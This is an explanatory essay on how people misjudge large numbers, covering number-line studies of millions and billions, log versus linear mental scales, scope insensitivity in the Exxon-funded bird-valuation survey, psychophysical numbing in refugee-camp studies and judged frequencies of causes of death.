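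Landy, Silbert and Goldin also asked participants to evaluate imaginary geopolitical scenarios. Those who spaced the words evenly tended to be more optimistic about strategies that would achieve very little than those who placed numbers linearly. Suppose a government is $1 billion short and a minister has a plan to save $5 million. The plan covers 0.5% of the shortfall, but $5 million is just past halfway on an evenly spaced line from a thousand to a billion, so the plan could seem to cover about half. Landau gives the real example of the U.S. National Science Foundation, which received $7.463 billion in 2016, when the federal government spent $3.54 trillion. Someone who thinks of a billion as fairly close to a trillion might take this for a large part of the budget, though it was about 0.2%.

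However, this result is only a correlation. People who place numbers linearly may be better educated or generally more careful, and either could make them harder to impress with a weak plan. A better test would be to change how people place the numbers and then ask them about the scenarios.

Landy, Charlesworth and Ottmar (2016), in *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation*, tested whether number words influence a wider group. If "thousand", "million" and "billion" divide the line into categories, people's marks and response times should jump near the boundaries, for example between 990 million and 1.1 billion. The 2013 results had suggested that only a minority of students used these boundaries, but this time most or all participants showed jumps. Even participants who placed one million correctly were influenced by the words. They exaggerated the differences between numbers within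 a category, while the inaccurate participants moved their marks toward the middle of the category.

### A logarithmic inner scale

Number-line tasks became popular through research on children. *The Development of Numerical Estimation* (Siegler and Opfer, 2003) reported that second and fourth graders placed numbers roughly linearly between 0 and 100 but logarithmically between 0 and 1,000, while sixth graders and adults were mostly linear on both lines. Kindergarten children may put 10 near the middle of a line from 0 to 100. Siegler and Opfer concluded that children have several ways of representing numbers and learn with experience to use the right one more often. Many psychologists have since described this development as a shift from a logarithmic mental scale to a linear one.

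Western children see rulers, lift buttons and page numbers before they start school, so their behaviour cannot show which scale people would use without them. Dehaene and colleagues therefore tested 33 adults and children from the Mundurucu, who had little or no schooling. Participants saw a line with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right, and pointed to where each number belonged. The numbers were presented as dots, tones or spoken words. Participants received training only on the two ends of the line.

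The Mundurucu's average answers followed a curve, with 3 or 4 in the middle. The middle of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5 if the scale is linear and about 3.2, the square root of 10, if it is logarithmic. American adults placed spoken numerals and up to ten dots linearly, but they too compressed the scale for tones and for 10 to 100 dots. The Mundurucu with the most schooling placed Portuguese number words linearly, but placed Mundurucu words and dots for the same numbers logarithmically. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that everyone starts with a logarithmic scale, and speculated that people learn a linear one by measuring things and by adding and subtracting.

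The conclusion depends on whether participants understood the line as a scale. Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann (2012), in *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group*, point out that in 13 of the 35 Mundurucu runs, participants used only the two ends. If some people put 4 at the left end and others put it at the right, the average falls in between, so averaging can produce a smooth curve that nobody's answers followed. Dehaene and colleagues had mentioned that some participants used only the ends, and they reported that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation for the curve.

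Núñez and his co-authors then ran a similar task with the Yupno, farmers in the mountains of Papua New Guinea, whose language has number words beyond twenty. They first checked that participants knew exactly what the words for one to ten meant by asking them to pick those numbers of fruit from a pile. The 14 unschooled adults who passed put every number at one end of the line or the other. Six adults with more schooling used the whole line, though they favoured the ends more than Californians did. The sample is small, but the result shows that people can have exact number concepts without thinking of numbers as points along a line.

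Researchers also dispute what the Mundurucu curve means. Jessica Cantlon and others proposed that people's inner scale is linear but their perception gets blurrier as numbers grow. People would then place a number by how easily they can tell it from the two ends of the line. Because that depends on ratios, their placements would follow a logarithmic curve. Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2009), in *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"*, object that this does not explain why the same person would place Portuguese number words linearly and dots logarithmically.

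They also describe how to tell the two theories apart from the pattern of people's mistakes. When someone repeatedly estimates 50 dots, a logarithmic inner scale with constant blur should make 100 as common an answer as 25, because each is wrong by a factor of two. A linear scale should make 75 as common as 25, because each is wrong by 25. They wrote that every result so far, including recordings from neurons in monkeys, favoured the logarithmic scale. But those results came from visible collections, and they do not show that people use the same scale for a written "million".

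Adults show a trace of logarithmic behaviour when they place written numbers on a line. Dotan and Dehaene (2016), in *On the origins of logarithmic number to position mapping*, tracked people's fingers as they moved toward the place for a two-digit number. The fingers passed through a logarithmic stage before ending in nearly linear positions. Dotan and Dehaene attribute this stage to people processing small numbers faster, which lets the finger turn toward the right place sooner. If they are right, a logarithmic inner scale isn't needed to explain it.

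### Proportions and landmarks

Barth and Paladino argued in 2011 that number-line answers mostly reflect how people judge proportions. To place 82 on a line from 0 to 100, a person has to compare 82 with the remaining 18, and people tend to overestimate small amounts relative to large ones. If people judge sizes with a log-log slope of b, the mark goes at

position = x^b / (x^b + (N − x)^b)

where x is the number's distance from the left end and N is the length of the whole line. With a slope of 1, this is simply x/N, the correct answer. With a slope of 0.8 on a line from 0 to 100, the formula puts 20 at about 25, 50 at exactly 50 and 80 at about 75. People therefore place small numbers too far right and large ones too far left, in an S-shaped curve. Someone who also uses the midpoint as a landmark makes the same errors on a smaller scale in each half. Psychologists call these cyclical power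 models.

Proportional models describe adults well. Patalano, Kayton and Barth (2023), in *Modeling the left digit effect in adult number line estimation*, note that adults' placements are highly accurate but alternate between too high and too low in a cyclical pattern. Adults also show a left digit effect, placing 401 noticeably further right than 399 although the two are almost equal. The written form of a number can evidently shift where people place it, even in a range they know well. For children, Slusser, Santiago and Barth (2013), in *Developmental Change in Numerical Estimation*, found that the proportional account fitted better than a shift from logarithmic to linear placement at every age they tested, for groups and for individuals. Supporters of the shift account still dispute this.

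The formula by itself cannot explain why someone would put one million in the middle of a line that ends at a billion. One million is a thousandth of the way along. The formula puts it 0.4% of the way along with a slope of 0.8, and about 3% with a slope of 0.5. Reaching 45% would take a slope of about 0.03, which would mean that people hardly respond to size. But the same people space numbers evenly within each half of the line. A better explanation is that they use "million" as a landmark, misplace it because it is the middle word in "thousand, million, billion", and then judge proportions sensibly on either side of it.

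### Misread symbols

People can also misplace numbers because they misunderstand the notation. In *Knowledge on the line*, Chesney and Matthews (2013) asked 34 students at the University of Notre Dame to place ordinary numbers, such as 4,960, on a line from 0 to 0.999 × 10^4.5. They chose this notation because they expected most students to read it as about 10,000, when it is about 31,600. A student who made this mistake would put 4,960 near the middle, about three times as far along as it belongs, and would have to crowd the numbers above 10,000 together at the right end.

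Below 10,000, the students' marks moved along the line 2.8 times as fast as they should have, and above 10,000 only a fifth as fast. Two straight lines with a bend between them described the answers almost perfectly. But a logarithmic curve also accounted for 92% of the variation, and researchers had taken similar fits in children as evidence of a logarithmic mental scale.

Chesney and Matthews then showed the students one slide with the number that belonged in the middle of the line. After that, the students' answers were linear and almost exactly right. In a second experiment, with 24 other students, the line ended at a number written as 0.999 × 10^4.4, which is about 25,000. When asked how large they had initially thought this number was, half the students said between 9,990 and 10,000, and only three gave a value close to the correct one.

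These students placed numbers up to 30,000 linearly when both the numbers and the ends of the line were in ordinary digits, so the notation alone could produce the curve, as with Oberholzer's unfamiliar place-value systems. Young children may have the same difficulty with ordinary digits, since many kindergartners cannot name numerals above 10. They might place the numbers they know in order and put all the others at the "big" end, and the result would look logarithmic. Chesney and Matthews offer this account of children only as speculation, and note that adults' misconceptions about an odd notation are shallower than a child's uncertainty about numbers.

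The adults who put one million in the middle fall somewhere between these cases. They have known the word "billion" for years, and most could probably say that it means a thousand million, but they seem to misjudge how much difference this makes. A reminder might correct their placements as quickly as the slide did. *Dealing with Big Numbers*, a study of very large times and distances, gives some support for this, since it found that an activity that lined up one scale with the next larger one made people's estimates more accurate.

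### Up to 100 million, and in euros

Large numbers are not always harder to place than small ones. Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024), in *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, randomly assigned 592 German speakers to place either 40 numbers on a line from 0 to 1,000 or the same numbers multiplied by 100,000 on a line from 0 to 100,000,000. The typical mark was off by about 6% of the number being placed on the first line and 7% on the second.

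Kreis and colleagues suggest that people may have mentally dropped the zeros, turning 48,600,000 out of 100,000,000 into 486 out of 1,000. They add that this cannot be the whole explanation, because Landy's participants also saw numbers ending in zeros and still did worse with large ones. But Landy's line, unlike theirs, went up to a billion, which matters if number words are the problem. Of the 40 numbers on their long line, 38 were at least one million, so participants were almost always comparing millions with millions, which Landy's participants also did well.

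The same people also estimated the populations of 46 countries, and their answers were typically off by a factor of about 2.2, far worse than their placements on the line. Those who did better on the number-line task made slightly better population estimates, but how often people had thought about country populations mattered about four times as much. Most of their error was therefore probably due to not knowing the populations. Researchers who ask people only for estimates can easily mistake this for a poor grasp of large numbers.

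Grimalda, Ottoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Money counts*, compared money with plain numbers. They randomly divided 271 adults, most of them highly educated, into four groups. Two groups saw the numbers 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500, and the other two saw pictures of euro banknotes with the same values. One group of each kind had a line with exact ends, 2 and 503. The other had a line with vague ends, "small" and "large" for numbers or "little" and "much" for money.

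With exact ends, both groups placed the values linearly, and a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the typical answers. With vague ends, the money answers became logarithmic, with a logarithmic curve accounting for 98% of the variation and a straight line for 77%. For plain numbers with vague ends, neither shape fit clearly better on the first attempt, and the answers were closer to linear on the second. On both kinds of line, people placed most banknotes further right than the equivalent numbers.

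Grimalda and colleagues connect this to the diminishing value of each extra euro. More simply, placing an amount between "little" and "much" is a different task from placing it between "2" and "503". A person can know that €500 is ten times €50 and still think €50 is quite a lot. The experiment also changed more than the money, since one group saw photographs and the other saw digits, and the vague labels used different words. Results for values up to 500 are weak evidence about how people judge millions. But the groups came from the same population and saw the same seven values, and their answers were linear or logarithmic depending on the labels, which would be hard to explain with a single fixed inner scale. *Multiple spatial representations of number* (2009) had already reported signs of both scales when adults estimated the midpoint between two numbers.

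### Whether perception explains the errors

The roughness of the approximate number sense may also explain why people misplace a million on a line. Dehaene and colleagues suggested in 2008 that a logarithmic scale may "remain dormant in all of us for very large numbers". Some evidence supports this. Even educated adults judge how similar two written digits are partly by their ratio. Grimalda and colleagues also describe research from when the euro replaced national currencies. Students' estimates of prices varied more as the prices rose, roughly as a logarithmic scale would predict. Estimates were less precise in the new currency, and they improved as people got used to it.

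For numbers as large as a million, though, the evidence is mostly against a perceptual explanation. About half of Landy's participants placed the numbers linearly, which is hard to explain if everyone's perception compresses them. Most of the others spaced numbers evenly below a million and above it, but changed the spacing at the word "million". A perceptual scale should not change there, because neither vision nor the brain's rough sense of quantity should treat 999,000 and 1,000,000 as different kinds of number. People also did as well on a line up to 100 million as on one up to 1,000.

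Dehaene, a leading supporter of the logarithmic scale, has since proposed a theory that ties written numbers less closely to perception. In *Origins of numbers*, Dehaene, Sablé-Meyer and Ciccione (2025) argue that people build exact numbers by combining smaller ones through addition and multiplication. On this theory, someone can understand a billion as a thousand times a million without any sense of its size, just as they can understand "2 × 5" and "3 × 4" without knowing which is larger. People have to learn separately how large each number is, and they can learn it badly. According to the paper, even educated adults are so poorly calibrated that they call a group of 50 dots "thirty".

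Several tests could still show that perception is responsible. The simplest is to measure how well people tell two clouds of dots apart, as Revkin and colleagues did, and then ask the same people to place numbers between a thousand and a billion. If perceptual limits cause the errors, people who do worse with the dots should compress the line more than others with equal schooling and arithmetic skill. People's marks should also follow a smooth curve, and their errors should be skewed in the way expected from a logarithmic scale. Practice with dots should improve their placement of written numbers.

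Comparing languages would test the rival explanation more directly. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousand, with separate words for 10,000 and 100 million but none for a million, which is "a hundred ten-thousands". If the errors come from perception, Chinese and English speakers' answers should bend in the same way. If they come from number words, Chinese speakers should have no particular trouble with a million, and their answers should bend at 100 million.

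## Paying to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and saving 4,500 lives

People can place numbers accurately on a line and still largely ignore them when deciding what to pay. In a 1991 survey, shoppers near Atlanta said they would pay about $80 a year to keep 2,000 birds from dying in oil and about $88 to keep 200,000 from dying. The survey is the best-known example of this scope insensitivity, and it came out of a dispute with a great deal of money at stake.

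### An oil spill and a survey method

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. American law already made polluters pay for damage to natural resources. That year, a federal appeals court ruled that the damages should include any nonuse value that could be measured reliably. Nonuse value is what people would pay to protect an animal or a place even if they never see or use it.

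No market sets a price on saving wild birds, so economists use contingent valuation surveys. People read about a programme and state the most they would pay for it, which is called their willingness to pay. An average of $80 a year per household comes to $80 million a year for every million households, so a company facing a damages claim based on such a survey has good reason to ask whether the answers mean anything.

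Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to test whether people offer more money when there is more to save (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues 1992, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*). They chose birds dying in waste-oil ponds after one of them read in a newspaper that these ponds had killed more birds than the Exxon Valdez oil spill. William Desvousges wrote in 2010 that he had expected the survey to pass this test.

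### What the shoppers read and what they offered

Recruiters approached people in two Atlanta shopping malls in May and June 1991 and got 1,205 completed questionnaires, which took 10 to 12 minutes each. They turned away full-time students, who might have had their parents' income in mind. The researchers chose Atlanta because it lies outside the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of the country, so few respondents would ever hunt or watch the birds.

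The questionnaire described ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States where migrating waterfowl landed and died. The government could require the owners to cover the ponds with wire nets, and oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. After a reminder to think about their income and expenses, respondents wrote the most their household would agree to pay each year. The three versions differed only in the number of birds that died. Each version also gave that number as a share of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl.

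| Birds saved each year | Share of all waterfowl, as worded | Share, calculated | Answers used | Mean offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1 percent | 0.02% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1 percent | 0.24% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2 percent | 2.4% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

From the smallest number of birds to the largest, the log-log slope is

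b = log(88/80) / log(200,000/2,000) = 0.041 / 2 ≈ 0.02

This figure is calculated from two averages, and the published scatter of the answers gives it a 95% margin of error from about −0.05 to 0.10. So people asked about 200,000 birds might truly have been willing to pay up to about 55% more than people asked about 2,000, but not close to ten times as much, let alone a hundred times.

At these averages, a million households would pay $40,000 per bird to save 2,000 birds and $440 per bird to save 200,000. A court that relied on the survey would set nearly the same damages for an accident that killed 2,000 birds as for one that killed 200,000.

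Desvousges and colleagues also fitted two statistical models that adjusted for things like age and whether the person hunted waterfowl. One gave average offers of $59, $59 and $71 for 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, a slope of about 0.04. The other gave $81, $80 and $123, a slope of about 0.09. In the second model, which fitted the data worse, the difference between offers for 200,000 birds and for the two smaller numbers was marginally significant.

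In their second experiment, one group valued a programme to limit the damage from oil spills of under 50,000 gallons, and another valued one that also covered larger spills. The second group offered less on average, $95 compared with $144, even though its programme did more. The median was $50 in both groups.

### Weak points of the bird study

The wording of the shares may have hidden the difference between the versions. Someone who paid attention only to the percentages saw "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent". The first two sound almost the same, and even the third is small. The researchers had a fair reason to include percentages, because people in earlier focus groups had worked them out for themselves. But people doing their own arithmetic would have found that the largest share was a hundred times the smallest, which the wording did not show.

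The researchers also had to drop 29% of the answers. About 17% of respondents gave no amount, and another 8% wrote zero for reasons that looked like a protest, such as thinking their household should not have to pay. The other dropped answers were implausibly large. Among the remaining answers, the standard deviation was about twice the mean, so a few generous people had a large influence on each mean. The medians, which a few large answers barely affect, were identical.

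Nearly half of the respondents were in their twenties, and all of them filled in the form during a shopping trip. Their income, attitudes and habits explained very little of the variation in how much they offered. That is a bad sign for any valuation survey, because people who have more money or care more about birds should usually offer more. Exxon funded the study, which is a reason to look closely at its design, but the results have held up better than critics might have hoped, as the next attempt with the same questionnaire shows.

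David Schkade and John Payne gave the bird question to 87 people, who talked through their reasoning aloud as they answered. The median offers to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds were $25, $30 and $50, and the means were $84, $62 and $122. Schkade and Payne reported that the number of birds had no significant effect. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that their test ignored the order of the three groups. When he tested for a steady rise, he found a statistically significant one. His equation implies that offers roughly doubled when the number of birds grew a hundredfold, a slope of about 0.15. So people who had more time to think, and an interviewer in the room, did respond to the number of birds, but still weakly.

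Carson also reanalyzed the original data after trimming the highest and lowest offers, and again found a significant rise, from about $48 for the smallest number of birds to the mid-$60s for the largest. He still accepts that the study should probably count as evidence for insensitivity, if one is willing to rely on a quick survey in a mall.

### Why the offers barely moved

Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and Schkade suggested in 1999 that people in such surveys respond to a mental picture. On reading about the ponds, a person may imagine one exhausted bird soaked in oil, feel sorry for it and express that feeling as a dollar amount. The picture is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000, so the number of birds has little effect on the amount. This explanation fits the medians well.

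Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had earlier argued that people pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. If people get that feeling from contributing $25, saving 100 times as many birds may not add to it. Their best-known example was a telephone survey in Toronto. They wrote that people would pay only slightly more in taxes to protect fish in all the lakes of Ontario than in Muskoka, a small part of the province. However, they never published a statistical test, and when Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph, he found that the offers for the whole province were 50% higher. He adds that the original economic theory of this "warm glow" concerned voluntary gifts. The shoppers in Atlanta were considering higher prices that everyone would have to pay, which should give less of a warm glow than a donation.

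Economists mostly don't mind what motive people have for paying. A person who would really give up $80 for a good feeling about birds values the programme at $80. But the feeling may come from supporting any good cause, and then the $80 is little use in a damage claim for these particular birds.

People may also doubt that a programme would work, and doubt it more when it promises more. In a survey about horse farms in Kentucky, respondents offered less to preserve all the farms than to preserve 75% of them. The researcher, Richard Ready, thought respondents found complete preservation implausible. Doubt can cancel out a difference of a quarter or a half between two plans much more easily than the hundredfold difference between saving 2,000 and 200,000 birds. If a respondent thinks the larger bird plan has half the chance of success of the smaller one, the expected number of birds saved is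 still 50 times larger, so disbelief would have to be extreme to explain the bird results by itself.

The pretests for the bird survey suggest a more ordinary explanation. When the researchers discussed early drafts with small groups, many people guessed what the programme would cost them instead of saying what it was worth to them. Covering the ponds with nets costs the same however many birds land there. The final questionnaire told people in bold type to give their own value, but anyone who still guessed the cost had no reason to give a different answer for a different number of birds. Other people in the pretests worried that children might fall into the ponds, so the researchers added a line saying that the ponds were in remote areas. Someone who was paying to protect children, or to clean up the oil business, would also have offered the same amount whichever version they saw.

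Finally, the nets would have saved every bird in danger in all three versions, whether that was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. A person who judges a programme by the share of a problem it removes would rate all three alike. The experiment can't separate this habit from the other causes, because that share never varied.

### How much more should people pay?

Limited budgets are one reason not to expect a slope of 1 for payments. If payments rose in strict proportion to the number of birds, $80 a year for 2,000 birds would become $8,000 a year for 200,000. Even for people with plenty of money, each additional unit of most goods is worth less than the one before. Someone might pay $20 for a first lakeside park near home, $10 for a second and nothing for a tenth. Their total payment rises less than proportionally with the number of parks, so the slope is below 1 even though they have made no mistake.

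In the bird study, the average household valued the first 2,000 birds at 4 cents each. The other 198,000 added $8 in total, or 0.004 cents each. Anyone who defends those answers as ordinary diminishing value has to accept that a bird among the first 2,000 was worth about a thousand times as much as one of the rest.

It is very hard to believe that someone who cares about how many waterfowl there are would offer about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. The largest number of deaths was only 2.4% of the 8.5 million birds in the flyway. Suppose the person's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the population, so that a thousand extra birds matter much less in a large flock than in a small one. Losing 200,000 birds is then still about 101 times as bad as losing 2,000, because the flock is nearly the same size in both cases. A household could also fit this difference within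 its budget by offering 88 cents to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000.

But people may object to animals dying in oil whatever the size of the flock, and perhaps most of that objection is there by the time 2,000 have died. This argument was part of the reply to critics of contingent valuation, who had proposed stricter tests. The economist Peter Diamond argued that the answers should add up, so that a household's payment for 200,000 birds equals its payment for the first 2,000 plus what it would pay for the other 198,000 once the first were safe. People can fail this test even if they pay more for more birds, because the increase may be too small. According to Carson, Diamond's version for the bird study depends on assuming that people see no difference between preventing birds' deaths in oil and adding the same number of birds to the population. He argues that economic theory on its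 own requires only that people not pay less for more of something they want, and does not determine how much more they should pay.

So economists agree that people should offer more for a larger amount of a good, but not on how much more. In 1993, a panel of experts convened by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government agency, mentioned the bird study in its report on these surveys. The panel required any survey of nonuse value to pass a scope test, in which separate groups value different amounts of the good and the group with the larger amount offers significantly more. Whether a survey passes depends heavily on how many people take part. If answers varied as much as they did in Atlanta, about 6,000 people in each group would usually be enough to make the difference between $80 and $88 statistically significant, although the slope would still be only 0.02.

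### Carson's defence of well-designed surveys

Diamond and another economist, Jerry Hausman, wrote in 1994 that they knew of no scope tests by supporters of the method. Carson, who had led the State of Alaska's survey of the spill's damages, listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups offered significantly different amounts for different quantities or qualities of a good. He judged nonuse value important in 19 of them, including surveys about old-growth forests, wetlands and debris on distant beaches. Two large surveys with in-person interviews and extensive visual aids gave the clearest results, with less than one chance in a thousand of such a difference arising by luck.

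Carson blames the failures on small samples, poor descriptions, programmes that people don't believe in, and methods, such as telephone calls and mall interviews, that don't encourage close attention. One survey about toxic substances in fish showed no difference between a full and a partial information programme until the researcher made the questions easier to understand. Some early surveys on food safety found that people paid no more for a larger cut in risk. Carson leaves open whether the cause was the short telephone interviews, the difficulty of explaining tiny risks or the lack of a believable way to reduce them.

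He also argues that insensitivity would be surprising because people attend closely to the wording of other surveys. In an experiment that the pollster Stanley Payne described in 1951, 82% of people agreed that something "should" be done to make medical bills easier to pay, 77% that something "could" be done, and 63% that something "might" be. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the three words mean different things, while 2,000 and 200,000 differ only in amount. People may respond to the first kind of change but not the second.

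His long list refutes the claim that people in these surveys never respond to scope. It doesn't show that they respond enough, because he counted any difference significant at the 10% level, whatever its size. He gives both amounts for only a few cases, including a survey by Diamond and colleagues on keeping development out of wilderness areas in the Rocky Mountain states. People offered an average of $29 to protect one large area and $79 to protect all 57, which together had about ten times as much land. That is a slope of about 0.44. The table compares this with the bird results, and all the slopes are calculated from published figures.

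| Survey | Increase in the good | Offers compared | Log-log slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Desvousges and colleagues, means | 100 times | $80 and $88 | 0.02 |
| Birds, Desvousges and colleagues, better-fitting model | 100 times | $59 and $71 | 0.04 |
| Birds, Schkade and Payne, means | 100 times | $84 and $122 | 0.08 |
| Birds, Schkade and Payne, medians | 100 times | $25 and $50 | 0.15 |
| Wilderness, Diamond and colleagues, means | about 10 times | $29 and $79 | 0.44 |

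Diminishing value and limited budgets could plausibly explain a slope of 0.44, but a slope of 0.02 is much harder to explain that way. Exxon paid for the surveys behind both figures, which suggests that the good being valued and the way people learn about it matter at least as much as who runs the study.

Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the bird study, said in a 2010 foreword that detecting a response to scope was still difficult. He thinks the usual test is too demanding. Shoppers in a market can compare the small and large versions of a product side by side (psychologists call this joint evaluation), but people in a scope test see only one (separate evaluation). When the same person values several amounts, the larger ones almost always get higher offers. Critics reply that people then raise their offers just to look consistent. That doesn't fully explain at least one survey, in which Californians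 valued three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake. They put a high value on the first two but very little on the third, which would have toppled many of the rock towers that the lake is famous for.

### The method of calculation matters too

Most later surveys ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person would vote for a programme that cost their household $50, rather than asking them to name an amount. Different people see different prices. The yes-or-no format is closer to a real vote, but each answer shows only whether the person values the programme at more or less than one price. Researchers therefore have to estimate the average from the share of people who say yes at each price.

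*A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) used 120 data sets from 51 articles to study how much the result of a yes-or-no survey depends on the researcher's method ("SBC" stands for single binary choice, the yes-or-no format). The average survey had only about 71 people at each price. In 22% of comparisons between neighbouring prices, the share saying yes did not fall as the price rose, and on average 23% of people still said yes near the top of the price range. Surveys therefore often don't show how much the most willing people would pay, so the average depends on what the researcher assumes about them.

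The Exxon-funded oil-spill survey had the same problem. When the researchers asked whether people would pay $1,000 a year, 34% said yes, but when they let people name their own amount, only 3% wrote $1,000 or more.

Whitehead and colleagues then repeated 52 tests from 16 studies in which one group should have been willing to pay more than another. Whether the groups differed significantly could depend on the method used to estimate the average. The paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other on which methods find more differences, so the paper doesn't settle whether the usual methods make surveys look better or worse. But if the result can change with the method, a simple count of surveys that pass and fail, like Carson's, is weaker evidence for either side than it seems.

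### Saving 4,500 lives in a small or a large camp

The argument from diminishing value should apply less to human lives, since the last life saved is presumably worth as much as the first. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues proposed that people nevertheless feel less about each additional death as the total grows, just as perceived brightness grows more slowly than the light's intensity. They called this "psychophysical numbing".

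In an earlier study, Slovic and others found that the perceived size of a war's death toll rose with the true number at a slope of 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths would seem only about twice as large. When the researchers gave the same losses as deaths per day instead of per war, the slope was 0.99, so perceived size rose almost exactly in proportion to the true number.

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked whether saving a fixed number of lives seems to be worth less when more people are in danger. In their first study, 54 students imagined that they were officials in a small developing country choosing between programmes of about equal cost. Two would bring clean water to Rwandan refugees who were dying of cholera in Zaire. Each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000.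 The other two programmes dealt with roads and unemployment at home.

The students compared each refugee programme with the roads programme and with the jobs programme, but never saw the two refugee programmes together. The scale ran from 6 points in favour of the refugees to 6 points against. The programme for the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the large camp −0.20. When asked directly at the end, 44% of the students said it was better to save the lives in the small camp, 42% had no preference and 14% favoured the large camp, though nearly all knew that the number of lives was the same.

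Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found little evidence that two reasonable concerns explained the preference for the small camp. Bringing scarce water to 250,000 desperate people could start a riot, and people in a large, crowded camp might catch the disease again. Only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned contagion, and several of those thought it was a reason to help the large camp.

In the second study, 162 students judged whether to send a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day. In a camp of 11,000, the plane would meet another 45% of the camp's need for clean water, for example raising the share met from 5% to 50%. In a camp of 250,000, it would meet another 2%. Students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send the plane 93% of the time for small camps and 59% of the time for large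 ones.

The effect is large, but the way the study presented the numbers contributed to it. The students read about the 1,500 people in the introduction, while the descriptions of the camps gave only each camp's size and the percentages. A later check found that only 60% realised that the plane would save about the same number of lives in either camp. Another 23% thought it would save more in the large camp, and 17% thought it would save more in the small one. The researchers left out the last group, for whom preferring the small camp made sense.

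In the third study, 165 students imagined running a charity and decided how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. They answered three times, for a disease that killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students required more lives to be saved when the disease killed more people, and their median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% gave the same number each time, and their median was only 100.

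The students then ranked three treatments, which would save 10,000 of the 15,000 patients with one disease, 15,000 of the 160,000 with another, and 20,000 of the 290,000 with the third. Only about 16% ranked them by the share of patients saved, while at least half ranked them by the number of lives saved. So most of the apparent numbing went away when the students could see the number of lives saved for all three diseases at once.

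### The 2021 replications

*Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first two studies online, in five rounds, with 4,799 people from the United States and Britain. The second study replicated in both attempts. The first gave the opposite result in all three, with people preferring to save the 4,500 lives in the larger camp.

Effect sizes are given as partial eta-squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors in the design. It ranges from 0 to 1.

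| Study | Original | Replications | Direction in the replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 4,500 lives | 0.14 | 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13 | Reversed: larger camp preferred |
| Second study, water plane | 0.55 | 0.62 and 0.24 | Same: smaller camp preferred |

Chance is not a good explanation for three reversals in a row, two of them about as strong as the original effect or stronger. The original result, from 54 students in one course, is more likely to have been due to chance or specific to those students and that summer, when the Rwandan refugees were on the news every day. Ziano and colleagues discuss possible causes of the difference between the two studies, including whether people judge the programmes alone or together, how they compare the programmes, what they know, their politics and whether they put their own country first.

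Another possible explanation is that the tasks differed, though nobody has tested this directly. In the first study, the refugee programmes competed with roads and jobs, so a camp of 250,000 may have looked like the more serious emergency. In the second, there were no competing causes, and every page showed what percentage of the camp's need the plane would meet. People who judge by that percentage will always favour the small camp.

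The better-supported part of psychophysical numbing is therefore a preference for solving a large share of a problem, which appears when the description makes the share clear. This preference may also explain some of the bird results, since the nets were supposed to prevent all the deaths in the ponds, however many there were. The broader claim, that people care less about saving a given number of lives whenever more are at risk, failed when the replications tested it with the 4,500 lives. It also fits poorly with the earlier study of wars, in which changing "deaths per war" to "deaths per day" raised the slope from 0.32 to 0.99.

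## Estimating yearly deaths from 41 causes

The students in the refugee studies were told how many lives were at stake, but people who worry about tornadoes or diabetes usually have to guess. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested how good such guesses are, using 41 causes of death from American statistics. Botulism, a rare kind of food poisoning, killed about 2 people a year, car accidents about 55,000 and heart disease about 738,000.

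### Comparing two causes at a time

In the first experiment, 111 students in Eugene, Oregon, and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters compared 106 pairs of causes of death. The researchers chose the League, a civic group, to represent the best-informed people in town. For each pair, participants decided which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. A logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000,000 at the top of the answer sheet showed participants that very large answers were acceptable.

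The students chose the right cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%, when guessing would have given 50%. Both groups were usually right if one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other. But some of their mistakes were large. Only 20% of the students knew that strokes killed more people than all accidents combined, although strokes killed 85% more. Asthma killed over 900 times as many people as botulism, but the students' average answer was 1.5 times. Car accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, but the students' average answer was 356 times.

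These averages are geometric means, which researchers get by averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting the result back. This keeps a few huge answers from dominating the average. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100.

The log-log slope was about 0.57 for the students and 0.70 for the League members. On the students' line, a true ratio of 100,000 becomes an estimated ratio of only about 1,000. Individual answers were much less accurate than the averages. The typical student was off by a factor of 22.5 and the typical League member by a factor of 17.6.

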